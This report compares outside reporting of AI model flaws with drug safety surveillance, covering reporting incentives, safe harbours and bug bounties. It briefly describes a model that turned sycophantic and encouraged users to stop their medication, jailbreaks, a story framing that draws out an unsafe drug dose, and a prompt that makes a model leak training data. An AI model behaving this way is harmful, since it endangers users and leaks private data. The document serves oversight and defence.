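# Getting outside safety findings about AI models turned into fixes: lessons from drug safety surveillance

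## What happens when an outsider finds a fault in an AI model?

AI flaw reporting means telling an AI company, or another body able to act, about a fault that someone outside the company has found in its model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release. But billions of people now use general-purpose AI, often in settings that no developer tested, and many faults come to light only in use. A finding can lead to a repair only if someone reports it and the recipient believes it and has a reason to act.

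Medicine handles an older version of this problem through pharmacovigilance, or drug safety surveillance, which monitors medicines already on sale for harms. Regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, look for patterns, and sometimes change a drug's label or take the drug off the market. Several researchers want AI governance to learn from this experience. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that a system for reporting adverse events (harms that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them) would give governments evidence about AI that they now lack. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) drew design lessons from nine safety-critical industries, including pharmaceuticals.

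When an outsider finds a fault in an AI model, the process for getting it fixed is still largely informal. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, about a week after the update, OpenAI had reversed it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, attribute the quick response to the large number of people posting about the same problem, which was also easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Faults that affect few users, or that make dull posts, don't attract the same attention.

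People who could fix these quieter faults often never hear about them. According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, many researchers who find flaws either do not report them or tell only one developer when several developers' models have the same flaw.

### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or conduct, whether or not harm has occurred. This is close to the definition that *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopted after surveying 12 existing reporting systems. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), counted as a flaw any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. That test suits a model with one job, such as spotting malware, but is hard to apply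 to a chatbot offered for nearly everything. A policy-based test gives whoever reads a report something firmer to check it against.

An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a narrower official definition. It covers only events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*).

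A *hazard*, the term safety engineers use, is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues give the same definition for *vulnerability*, the term used by security specialists, who have an attacker in mind.

The terms for faults in AI models overlap, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a chatbot gives a painkiller dose far above the safe limit whenever a user phrases the question as part of a story. That tendency is a flaw from the day of release, even if no user has yet asked in that way. A safety engineer would call it a hazard, and a security researcher who can trigger it at will might call it a vulnerability. If a user takes the dose and ends up in hospital, that is an incident. If a relative steps in just before the user swallows the tablets, Wei and Heim would count the near miss as an incident, while the OECD's wording would make it a hazard, since it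 could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Wei and Heim also observed that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, so two databases may give different totals for the same events.

### Test results and personal accounts

The painkiller flaw could reach the developer in two quite different forms.

An evaluator might put 200 variants of the question to one named version of the model and find an unsafe dose in 30 of the replies. That is a failure rate of 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports on model outputs include a figure like this, along with the system concerned, the time, the policy at issue and the steps for reproducing the flaw. The developer's staff can then run the same prompts and see whether they get the same answers, so they don't need to trust the evaluator.

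Or a user might report that the chatbot told her father to double his tablets last month and he became ill. She may not know which version he was using or have a transcript, and his illness could have had another cause. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a single account like this is weak evidence about the system as a whole, but argue that many similar accounts, gathered over time, may reveal an underlying fault that warrants action. The developer therefore needs to store the account and compare it with others, whereas it needs to rerun the test to check the test result. Requiring reproduction steps for every report would exclude most users' accounts, while waiting for many complaints would delay action on a test result that the developer could have confirmed the same afternoon.

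The great majority of reports that drug regulators handle are personal accounts, so their methods should transfer best to reports from AI users. Software security is the closest model for handling reproducible test results. It has about 30 years of experience with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developer first and the public after an agreed or fixed period.

The two forms can overlap. If a user shares a saved conversation, the developer can rerun it, and an evaluator can use a cluster of vague complaints to decide what to test.

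### Who the outside finders are

A third-party evaluator, in the broad sense, is any person or organization outside the developer that tests a model, with or without a contract or special access. Longpre and Appel use the term more narrowly. They call a company's own testing first-party, contracted research second-party, and research without a contract third-party, though they allow for grey areas.

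Contracted evaluators work by agreement with the developer and usually have a contact there for their results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), a government tester, is independent of the companies but may also test their models by agreement with them. Academics mostly work without a contract, and a company's terms of service may forbid methods they rely on, such as automated data collection.

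Security researchers approach faults in AI models with habits and institutions from software security, which fit AI imperfectly. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, the CERT coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University issued a vulnerability note. But the flaw never received an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* cites the case as a sign that existing disclosure arrangements have little precedent for faults in machine-learning models.

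Users are by far the largest group and usually have the least technical evidence, but they know things that testers do not. In the GPT-4o episode, some users knew what to expect in their own line of work, so they noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks.

### How drug safety surveillance works

Manufacturers test a drug on patients before a regulator approves it, but the trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a reaction strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of containing no cases, or (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000. If one case does appear, the investigators may well attribute it to chance. Once a million people take the drug, the same reaction will strike about 100 of them. Some harms also depend on conditions that trials rarely reproduce. *Texting-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Ensure Patient Safety*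 lists interactions with other drugs and diseases, and the effects of self-medication.

Early drug law concentrated on what happened before sale. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before marketing. Thalidomide showed that drugs also needed monitoring after sale. The drug, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, went on sale in Germany in the late 1950s and spread to more than 50 countries. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* about malformed babies. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports malformations in up to 20% of births where the mother had taken thalidomide, compared with a usual 1.5%. A German doctor, Lenz, independently raised the same suspicion. *Pharmacovigilance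 and bioethics* estimates that the drug harmed some 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had withheld approval for lack of safety data.

McBride's letter was a spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of a suspected adverse event. Over the next few years governments set up permanent channels for such reports, so that the next warning would not depend on a doctor writing to a journal. In 1962 US law began to require drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA. In the mid-1960s Britain introduced the Yellow Card scheme, which asked doctors and dentists to report unexpected reactions and now takes reports online and through an app. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* explains that a black triangle on the label marks a new medicine under additional monitoring, and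 that the scheme seeks reports of every suspected reaction to these medicines.

Countries began pooling their reports in 1968, when the World Health Organization started a drug monitoring programme with 10 member countries. It had 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. Members send their case reports to VigiBase, a central database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages. It held more than 28 million reports by 2022. The European Union's equivalent is EudraVigilance, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency asks anyone with a suspected side effect to report it, even when the cause is unclear (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). In the United States, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have jointly run a separate system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), since 1990.

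The FDA's drug database, which most published research calls FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System), recently changed its name. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency moved the data to a new platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026. The agency plans for AEMS to replace seven older databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year, and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA lists VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, but the change is mainly in how VAERS data are displayed. Fiscus notes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the VAERS website, reporting arrangements and requirements have not changed.

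A suspected drug reaction goes through several steps before it leads to any change. First, a clinician or patient reports it to the manufacturer or the regulator. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. Staff then translate the reporter's words into standard medical terms, so that "a hammering in my skull" and "a dull ache every afternoon" both enter the database as headache. FDA staff regularly examine the database for signals. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof. The FDA publishes a list of new signals every quarter and warns that being listed does not mean a drug has the risk.

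The agency then assesses whether the drug is associated with the harm, and may close the matter if it concludes that it is not. Otherwise it may require a new warning on the label or a formal plan for managing the risk, gather more data, or suspend or withdraw the drug. On 9 November, for example, the FDA (2026) required label changes for GLP-1 drugs, which are used to treat diabetes and obesity, because of a possible increased risk of a rare condition that damages the optic nerve.

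Drug safety reports are poor data. The FDA cautions that its database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified the information in them, and that the patient's illness or another medicine may explain the event. Nobody can calculate how often a reaction occurs from the reports alone, because they don't show how many people took the drug and an unknown share of cases is never reported. Publishing the reports faster doesn't fix these problems. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that it was unclear how the FDA would check claims that appear in real time.

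### Six steps from finding to repair

Both fields need the same sequence of work, though different people do it.

| Step | Medicines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A patient or clinician suspects that a drug did harm | A tester finds a flaw, or a user suspects one |
| Report | They tell the manufacturer or regulator | The finder tells the developer, a coordinating body or a public database |
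| Detect | Analysts find a signal among many reports | Staff reproduce a test result, or find a pattern in users' accounts |
| Decide | The regulator weighs cause, severity and benefit | Usually the developer judges severity and whether to act |
| Fix | New warning, restriction or withdrawal | Changed model, changed safeguard or return to an earlier version |
| Verify | Researchers check whether prescribing or harm has changed | Testers rerun the original prompts and look for new faults |

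A case can stall at any of these points. A researcher who posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) on social media without telling the developer has noticed a flaw but not reported it. Verification is easy to neglect because the matter looks closed by then. The FDA, for example, tracks each signal on its quarterly list only until it makes a decision or takes regulatory action, and then archives the entry.

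### How a model differs from a drug

A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A drug company cannot alter tablets that patients already have, and most regulatory action changes what doctors and patients know or what pharmacies may sell. Developers have less of this advantage with models whose weights they have released for download, because they do not control the machines that run the copies.

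Investigators can reproduce many model faults on demand. They can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times at little cost and without harming anyone. The closest equivalent in medicine is rechallenge, in which a doctor puts a patient at risk by restarting a suspect drug to see whether the reaction returns. Some AI faults are also hard to reproduce, particularly those that emerge over weeks of conversation with one person.

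AI models also change far more often than drugs do. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated dose, and a patient can usually read both off the packet. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, so two people who both say they used Claude may have used quite different systems.

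A general-purpose AI model has a more open range of uses than a drug. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and although doctors may prescribe it for others, it is still a treatment that a person takes into the body. People use the same AI model for legal research, medical notes, programming and companionship. Other companies also adapt the model, which Gailmard and colleagues note can introduce new risks or weaken existing safety features.

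Finally, some people look for faults in AI models so they can exploit them. A report that a pill damages the optic nerve is of little use to someone who wants to hurt people, but a precise report of how to get past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it.

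## Why do people report, and what stops them?

Reporting a fault takes time, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. A doctor's report of a suspected drug reaction usually doesn't help the patient who had it. Researchers have asked doctors for half a century, and patients more recently, why they don't report reactions. Few people have asked the same of those who find faults in AI models, so the drug studies are the best guide available to which obstacles matter and which remedies work.

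### Reasons for not reporting a drug reaction

In 1976 William Inman, who had helped set up Britain's Yellow Card scheme, listed attitudes that keep doctors from reporting. Doctors came to call them the "seven deadly sins". *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) gives the amended list as complacency, diffidence, ignorance, indifference, lethargy, greed, and fear and guilt.

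Later researchers have used Inman's categories to sort survey answers. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies of clinicians. Costa and colleagues looked for similar studies of patients and found only 13.

| Reason | What it usually means | Studies of clinicians citing it (of 65) | Studies of patients citing it (of 13) |
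|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Clinicians think only serious reactions need reporting; patients don't know that they can report | 56 (86%) | 10 |
| Lethargy | Putting it off, lack of interest, lack of time | 55 (85%) | 6 |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 30 (46%) | 6 |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 (45%) | 0 |
| Insecurity | Thinking it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 22 (34%) | 0 |
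| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after a report | 6 (9%) | Mentioned, but not counted separately |

These figures count the studies in which a reason came up, not the people who gave it. In the patient studies, 11% to 73% of respondents gave a reason that Costa and colleagues classed as ignorance.

"Lethargy" may also be an unfair description of why clinicians on a ward don't report. *Why clinicians don't report adverse drug events* (2018) describes 238 hours of observation in which clinicians investigated 65 suspected events and reported none to an outside agency. They did record the events in patients' charts, because colleagues needed to know. Reporting to an outside agency would have meant entering the same information again, under time pressure, about cases that often took several people to diagnose.

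The evidence is mixed on whether fear of legal liability stops people from reporting. *Medical students as adverse drug event managers* describes a Dutch project in which student teams found and reported drug reactions, then asked the attending doctors why they hadn't reported them. The doctors gave 146 reasons across 56 cases. None concerned lawsuits or money, and 33 were classed as indifference, such as not seeing the purpose of a report. But *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about 47% of health workers who answered the question agreed that fear of legal liability affects reporting. The difference may come partly from the questions, since it is easier to agree that fear matters in general than to name it as your own reason in a particular case. Local law and working conditions presumably matter too. About a third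 of the Ethiopian health workers also didn't know how to report.

Patients who report mostly want to add to knowledge about the drug, protect others or be heard. Many who stay silent think reporting is the doctor's job. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report. If AI users behave the same way, their reports will over-represent the faults that educated people run into.

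### What has raised drug reporting

Routledge and Bracchi sort the remedies into education, engineering, economics and enforcement. Most trials have tested education.

The best-known trial took place in northern Portugal. Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, randomly assigned doctors by area rather than individually (a cluster-randomised trial). They offered one-hour outreach visits to 1,388 doctors in four areas and compared them with 5,063 doctors in 11 others. The visits raised reporting about tenfold over the next 13 to 16 months (relative risk 10.23, 95% confidence interval 3.81 to 27.51). Reports in which the drug was a likely cause rose almost ninefold, so the increase did not come only from weak reports.

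The tenfold rise was small in absolute terms because these doctors had started from around 8 reports per 1,000 doctors a year. The visits added about 90 per 1,000, or one extra report a year for every 11 doctors.

The effect was strongest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled this trial with four later ones and found an overall odds ratio of 4.74, where 1 would mean no effect. It also tracked how the effect changed after the teaching ended.

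| Months after the teaching ended | Workshops (odds ratio) | Telephone calls (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.7 (not significant) |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 (not significant) |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.7 (not significant) |

Workshops were clearly more effective than phone calls, which lasted only a few minutes each. But results varied a lot across the five trials, four of which took place in Portugal and one in Spain. A Swedish trial that sent clinics an information letter three times in nine months found no significant effect.

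Bigger campaigns have raised reporting more, but it has still declined afterwards. Potlog Shchory and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders at one Israeli medical centre, with two others as controls. During the campaign, the odds of a report were 74 times those in the control centres, then gradually fell. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, describes an FDA-funded project in Rhode Island in the 1980s that raised annual reports 17-fold. Reporting dropped back once the project stopped.

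One way to encourage reporting is to make it less work, rather than asking people to care more about it. According to Nextgov's *E-Records Capture Drug Reactions* (2010), 26 doctors at two Boston hospitals reported no serious side effects in five months. In the same months a year later, with an automated tool built into their electronic records, they reported 217 side effects, about a fifth of them serious. The result is striking, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of a small group who knew they were in a study.

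A Cochrane review, a type of systematic review that medicine treats as a reference standard, reaches more cautious conclusions. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, assessed 15 studies with about 62,000 participants. They found low-certainty evidence that a teaching session with a reminder card and a form triples reporting, and that adding drug-reaction questions to the hospital discharge form doubles it. They could not tell whether a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records has any effect. With a link, doctors still have to decide to report, open the form and fill it in. They have to complete the discharge form anyway, so they see the drug-reaction questions without first deciding to report.

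Shalviri and colleagues were equally unsure about payments. The best long-running example comes from Wales. In April 2014, the health service there set every general practice a target of one Yellow Card per 2,000 patients a year and began sending out comparative figures every quarter. Deslandes, Bracchi and colleagues (2022) found in *Changes in suspected adverse drug reaction reporting via the yellow card scheme* that reports from general practitioners rose from 271 to 665 in the first year and 870 in the second. In England, which had no such target, reports were 17% above the same baseline in the first year and 37% above it in the second.

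Two of the seven Welsh health boards also offered incentives. In one, reports fell from 42 to 26 in the first year, before its incentive scheme began, then rose to 202 in the second, with the scheme in place. But reports also more than doubled in the five boards that never offered incentives, so the target and quarterly figures probably explain much of the increase. The boards also chose whether to offer incentives, and those that did may have been more committed to reporting in other ways.

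The Welsh gains lasted longer than most. Reporting kept rising until 2018–19, with the target still in place. Deslandes and colleagues cite an Irish scheme that paid doctors a small fee per report, but its effect disappeared within six weeks of the fee ending. The gains from a one-off campaign to encourage people to report AI faults would probably fade too. A standing target or a reporting tool inside the product has a better chance of producing lasting gains.

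Getting more reports does not always improve their quality. In Wales the share classed as serious fell from 41% to 33% over the two years, although the number of serious reports rose from 111 to 286. None of the 15 studies in the Cochrane review counted false reports. That omission matters more for AI companies that pay for findings than for drug safety, where few people have a reason to invent a reaction.

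No trial isolates the effect of replying to reporters. The quarterly figures given to practices in Wales showed how many reports they had sent, but not what happened to those reports. Clinicians rarely complain about a lack of feedback in the surveys, but those who have never reported could not have experienced it. Feedback probably matters more for whether people report again than for whether they report the first time.

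### Immunity for pilots who report

Aviation has a way to address the fear of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

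The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, opened a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could penalise or ground them. So in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove names from each report and send the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing.

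If the FAA later finds that a pilot with this slip broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Finally, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

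The scheme receives many reports, though no controlled trial shows how many of them are due to the immunity. It rewards pilots for reporting promptly, and it separates the people who learn from a mistake from the people who punish it. It also has firm limits, so a reckless pilot can't gain protection just by filing a report.

A reporting system for AI models needs to be designed to protect people for how they found a flaw, since they did not cause it. Pilots, in contrast, mostly need protection for the mistake they are reporting.

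### What AI reporters gain and risk

Security researchers have the most to fear. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, but testers have to try in order to learn whether the safeguards work. A developer can enforce those terms by closing an account, without going to court. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen (2024) describe how the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen, an artist, after he posted evidence that its model would produce near-copies of film stills. A researcher who loses an account can also no longer check whether the company has fixed the fault.

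Legal action is less likely, but its consequences would be worse. In the United States the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and because it covers security research, it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice.

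Academics can publish what they find, which gives them a motive to report that most doctors lack. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it emit passages of its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The delay did them little harm, because the finding was still new when the paper came out.

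However, publication is a much stronger incentive to report some findings than others. Journals and conferences favor new methods and general results, so a researcher who learns that one chatbot gives an unsafe dose of one painkiller doesn't have enough for a paper. Researchers also get little credit for rerunning a published attack on next month's model, although a developer would need that test to know whether a fix has lasted.

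Contracted evaluators don't usually fear a ban or a lawsuit, but they depend on the developer for early access, often for confidential information and sometimes for income. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time, and evaluators know this without being threatened. The contract may also limit what they can publish. When the evaluation organisation METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR assessment in November 2026.

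The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote a standard, AEF-1, to address this dependence. It sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of the work. Access matters because an evaluator who sees only a restricted version of a model, or has only a few days with it, may honestly report finding nothing. Readers also need transparency, because they can't tell whether a favourable report is complete unless they know who paid for it, who reviewed the text and what the contract kept out of it.

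AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that finds the conditions inconvenient can hire an evaluator who doesn't insist on them. Developers will have more reason to follow it if regulators, insurers or large customers refuse to rely on evaluations that don't meet it.

Ordinary users risk little by reporting and gain almost nothing. Someone who presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer normally isn't told what happened next. Many probably don't know that a company might want to hear about a harmful answer, just as many patients don't know that they can report a side effect. A short form inside the product is the obvious remedy, and the Boston and Welsh results give some reason to expect it to work. We have less evidence on how to persuade the public to report than on how to persuade professionals. Costa and colleagues mention a review of 28 studies on increasing the reporting of side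 effects, and only one of those studies was aimed at patients.

### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour is a promise, by contract or law, not to punish research done in good faith within stated rules. In software security, the rules commonly require researchers to use their own accounts, stop if they come across other people's data, and give the company time to act before publishing. A researcher who follows the rules has the company's permission, which weakens any claim that their access was unauthorised.

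For AI models, permission of this kind solves only half of the problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, distinguishes a legal safe harbour, under which the company won't sue, from a technical one, under which it won't suspend the researcher's account. The technical promise is harder to keep because automated systems check for abuse such as repeated requests for forbidden material, and a careful tester's prompts may be identical to an attacker's. The paper proposes letting independent reviewers, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

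*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) builds on this with a wider plan. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security bugs and include safe harbours, and a shared system for sending each report to every company it concerns. The rules of engagement let a developer judge whether a researcher acted in good faith by checking their conduct against the rules, rather than by its own opinion of the finding.

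Developers have voluntarily adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their disclosure policies. Such promises grew out of security work and often don't suit safety research. But OpenAI widened its promise to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt.

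Ten US state bills on advanced AI contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026). They also create no new offence for researchers. The bills come from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems, such as a company's network, and only indirectly with those who test the model itself.

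Disclose.io argues that these laws could still discourage research. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Authorised tests come nowhere near causing that much harm, but a developer meets the requirement by restricting what its model will help with, and it has little reason to ask whether the person making a suspicious request has permission. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests before legislators wrote the bills.

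Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, or access beyond what was authorised, that impairs data or a system. An authorised test is therefore not an attack, and developers don't have to include it in the risks they plan for. A safe harbour would also forbid developers from treating the tester as a misuser, which this law does not do.

Even when a company offers an explicit safe harbour, it and a researcher can disagree about whether the research was covered. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, as eSecurity Planet reported. A safe harbour also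 can't authorise tests of a supplier's software, such as the software Cathedral's agents went through, because a company can give permission only for its own systems.

### Bounties and the cost of bad reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws, and researchers can tell from its rules which flaws a company wants to know about. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for security bugs and excluded jailbreaks. In March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional security findings. Google's AI bounty, announced in October 2025, paid up to $30,000. It also excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google asked people to report through the product.

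Existing safety bounties concentrate on extreme risks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one method that works across many forbidden questions) against its safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI offered the same sum for a universal jailbreak on biological questions and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An academic who needs to publish might reasonably refuse to sign.

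In March 2026 OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems that are not security bugs, mainly attacks that turn its AI agents against their users. To qualify, these attacks had to work at least half of the time. Such a threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it would rule out the painkiller flaw described earlier, which produced an unsafe dose in 15% of replies. That is a serious fault in a product that millions of people consult.

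Paying for reports also attracts people who have found nothing but want the money. AI has made this much worse, because a chatbot can write a plausible vulnerability report in seconds. In July 2026, the software-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after what was described as a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

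Invalid reports take up the time of the people who have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a smaller project that makes a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had been genuine. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. On those figures, the team worked at least 30 hours for every real flaw. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

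AI developers can check reproducible flaws with less effort than curl could, because they can rerun the prompts automatically, but a person still has to read users' descriptions of problems. Private schemes usually admit only researchers with a record of good reports. This saves staff time but excludes first-time reporters, including most people who come across a fault in ordinary use.

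## How much goes unreported, and what is missed?

A drug regulator knows how many reports it has received but not how many reactions took place. To estimate the gap, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same harm. They may read the charts of every patient on a ward, question a sample of doctors, phone patients who have just started a drug, or search disease registries and hospital discharge records. They check how many of those cases were also reported to the regulator. If a ward review finds 100 reactions and six were reported, 94% went unreported.

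### Estimates for drugs

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 estimates from 12 countries of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, which is the best-known figure in the field, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

That spread makes the median a poor basis for estimating total reactions from the number reported. Using it means multiplying every count of reports by about 17, but the right multiplier would be less than 6 if the true rate of underreporting were 82%, and 50 if it were 98%. The review gives good reason to think that most reactions go unreported, but nobody can use it to estimate how many people a particular drug has harmed from 40 reports.

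Even life-threatening reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, nearly always to a drug, in which the skin detaches in sheets. It kills roughly a third of patients, and hospitals often treat it in burn units. For *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues asked Canada's 22 burn centres how many cases they had admitted between 1995 and 2000. The 14 that replied had admitted 250, and national hospital records suggested about 674 cases across the country. Canada's reporting programme had received 25 reports, equal to 10% of the burn centres' count and 4% of the national estimate.

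Both percentages are rough. The hospital records used one code for this reaction and two milder conditions, so Mittmann and colleagues estimated that 15.5% of the 4,349 coded cases, or 674, were the severe kind. They took that proportion from the reporting programme's own files. If doctors are more likely to report the severe kind, 674 is too high and 4% is too low. The 10% may be too high, because only about three of the 25 reports seemed to match a patient from the burn centres. The centres may have reported closer to 1% of their own patients than 10%, though the reports often lacked the details needed for a firm match.

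Australian hospitals have done much better, at least in the studies reviewed in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022). Staff at one centre submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Another study found reports for 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis (a sudden, severe allergic reaction) to drugs other than antimicrobials. In a third, staff reported 43.7% of 222 episodes of anaphylaxis caused by antimicrobials, but only to their own hospital's system, so some of those reports may never have reached the national regulator. Hospitals that study their own drug reactions also probably take reporting more seriously than most.

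Some newer estimates are extreme enough to show problems with the method. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) compared the number of events reported to FAERS with the number expected from drug labels, published research and data on drug use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ran from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event. For some other drugs it was above 100%. Duplicate reports, events with another cause or an expected number that was too low could each produce that result.

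In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues estimated that 0.006% of reactions to a glaucoma eye drop were reported, or about one in 17,000. The researchers, who work for the manufacturer, phoned 246 patients over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions. All were mild, and 81% were eye irritation. Very few people would report a stinging eye to a regulator, and the regulator would learn little from such reports. A low reporting rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harms it covers.

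Reports can also get lost after someone has made them. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) found that health workers in one Ghanaian municipality recorded about 1,200 suspected reactions over five years, but only about 3% reached the national centre. Nearly all the others came from public health programmes such as school deworming and had reached the municipal health office, which did not forward them. Training doctors and nurses to notice more reactions would not have got these reports to the national centre.

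### How uneven reporting distorts comparisons

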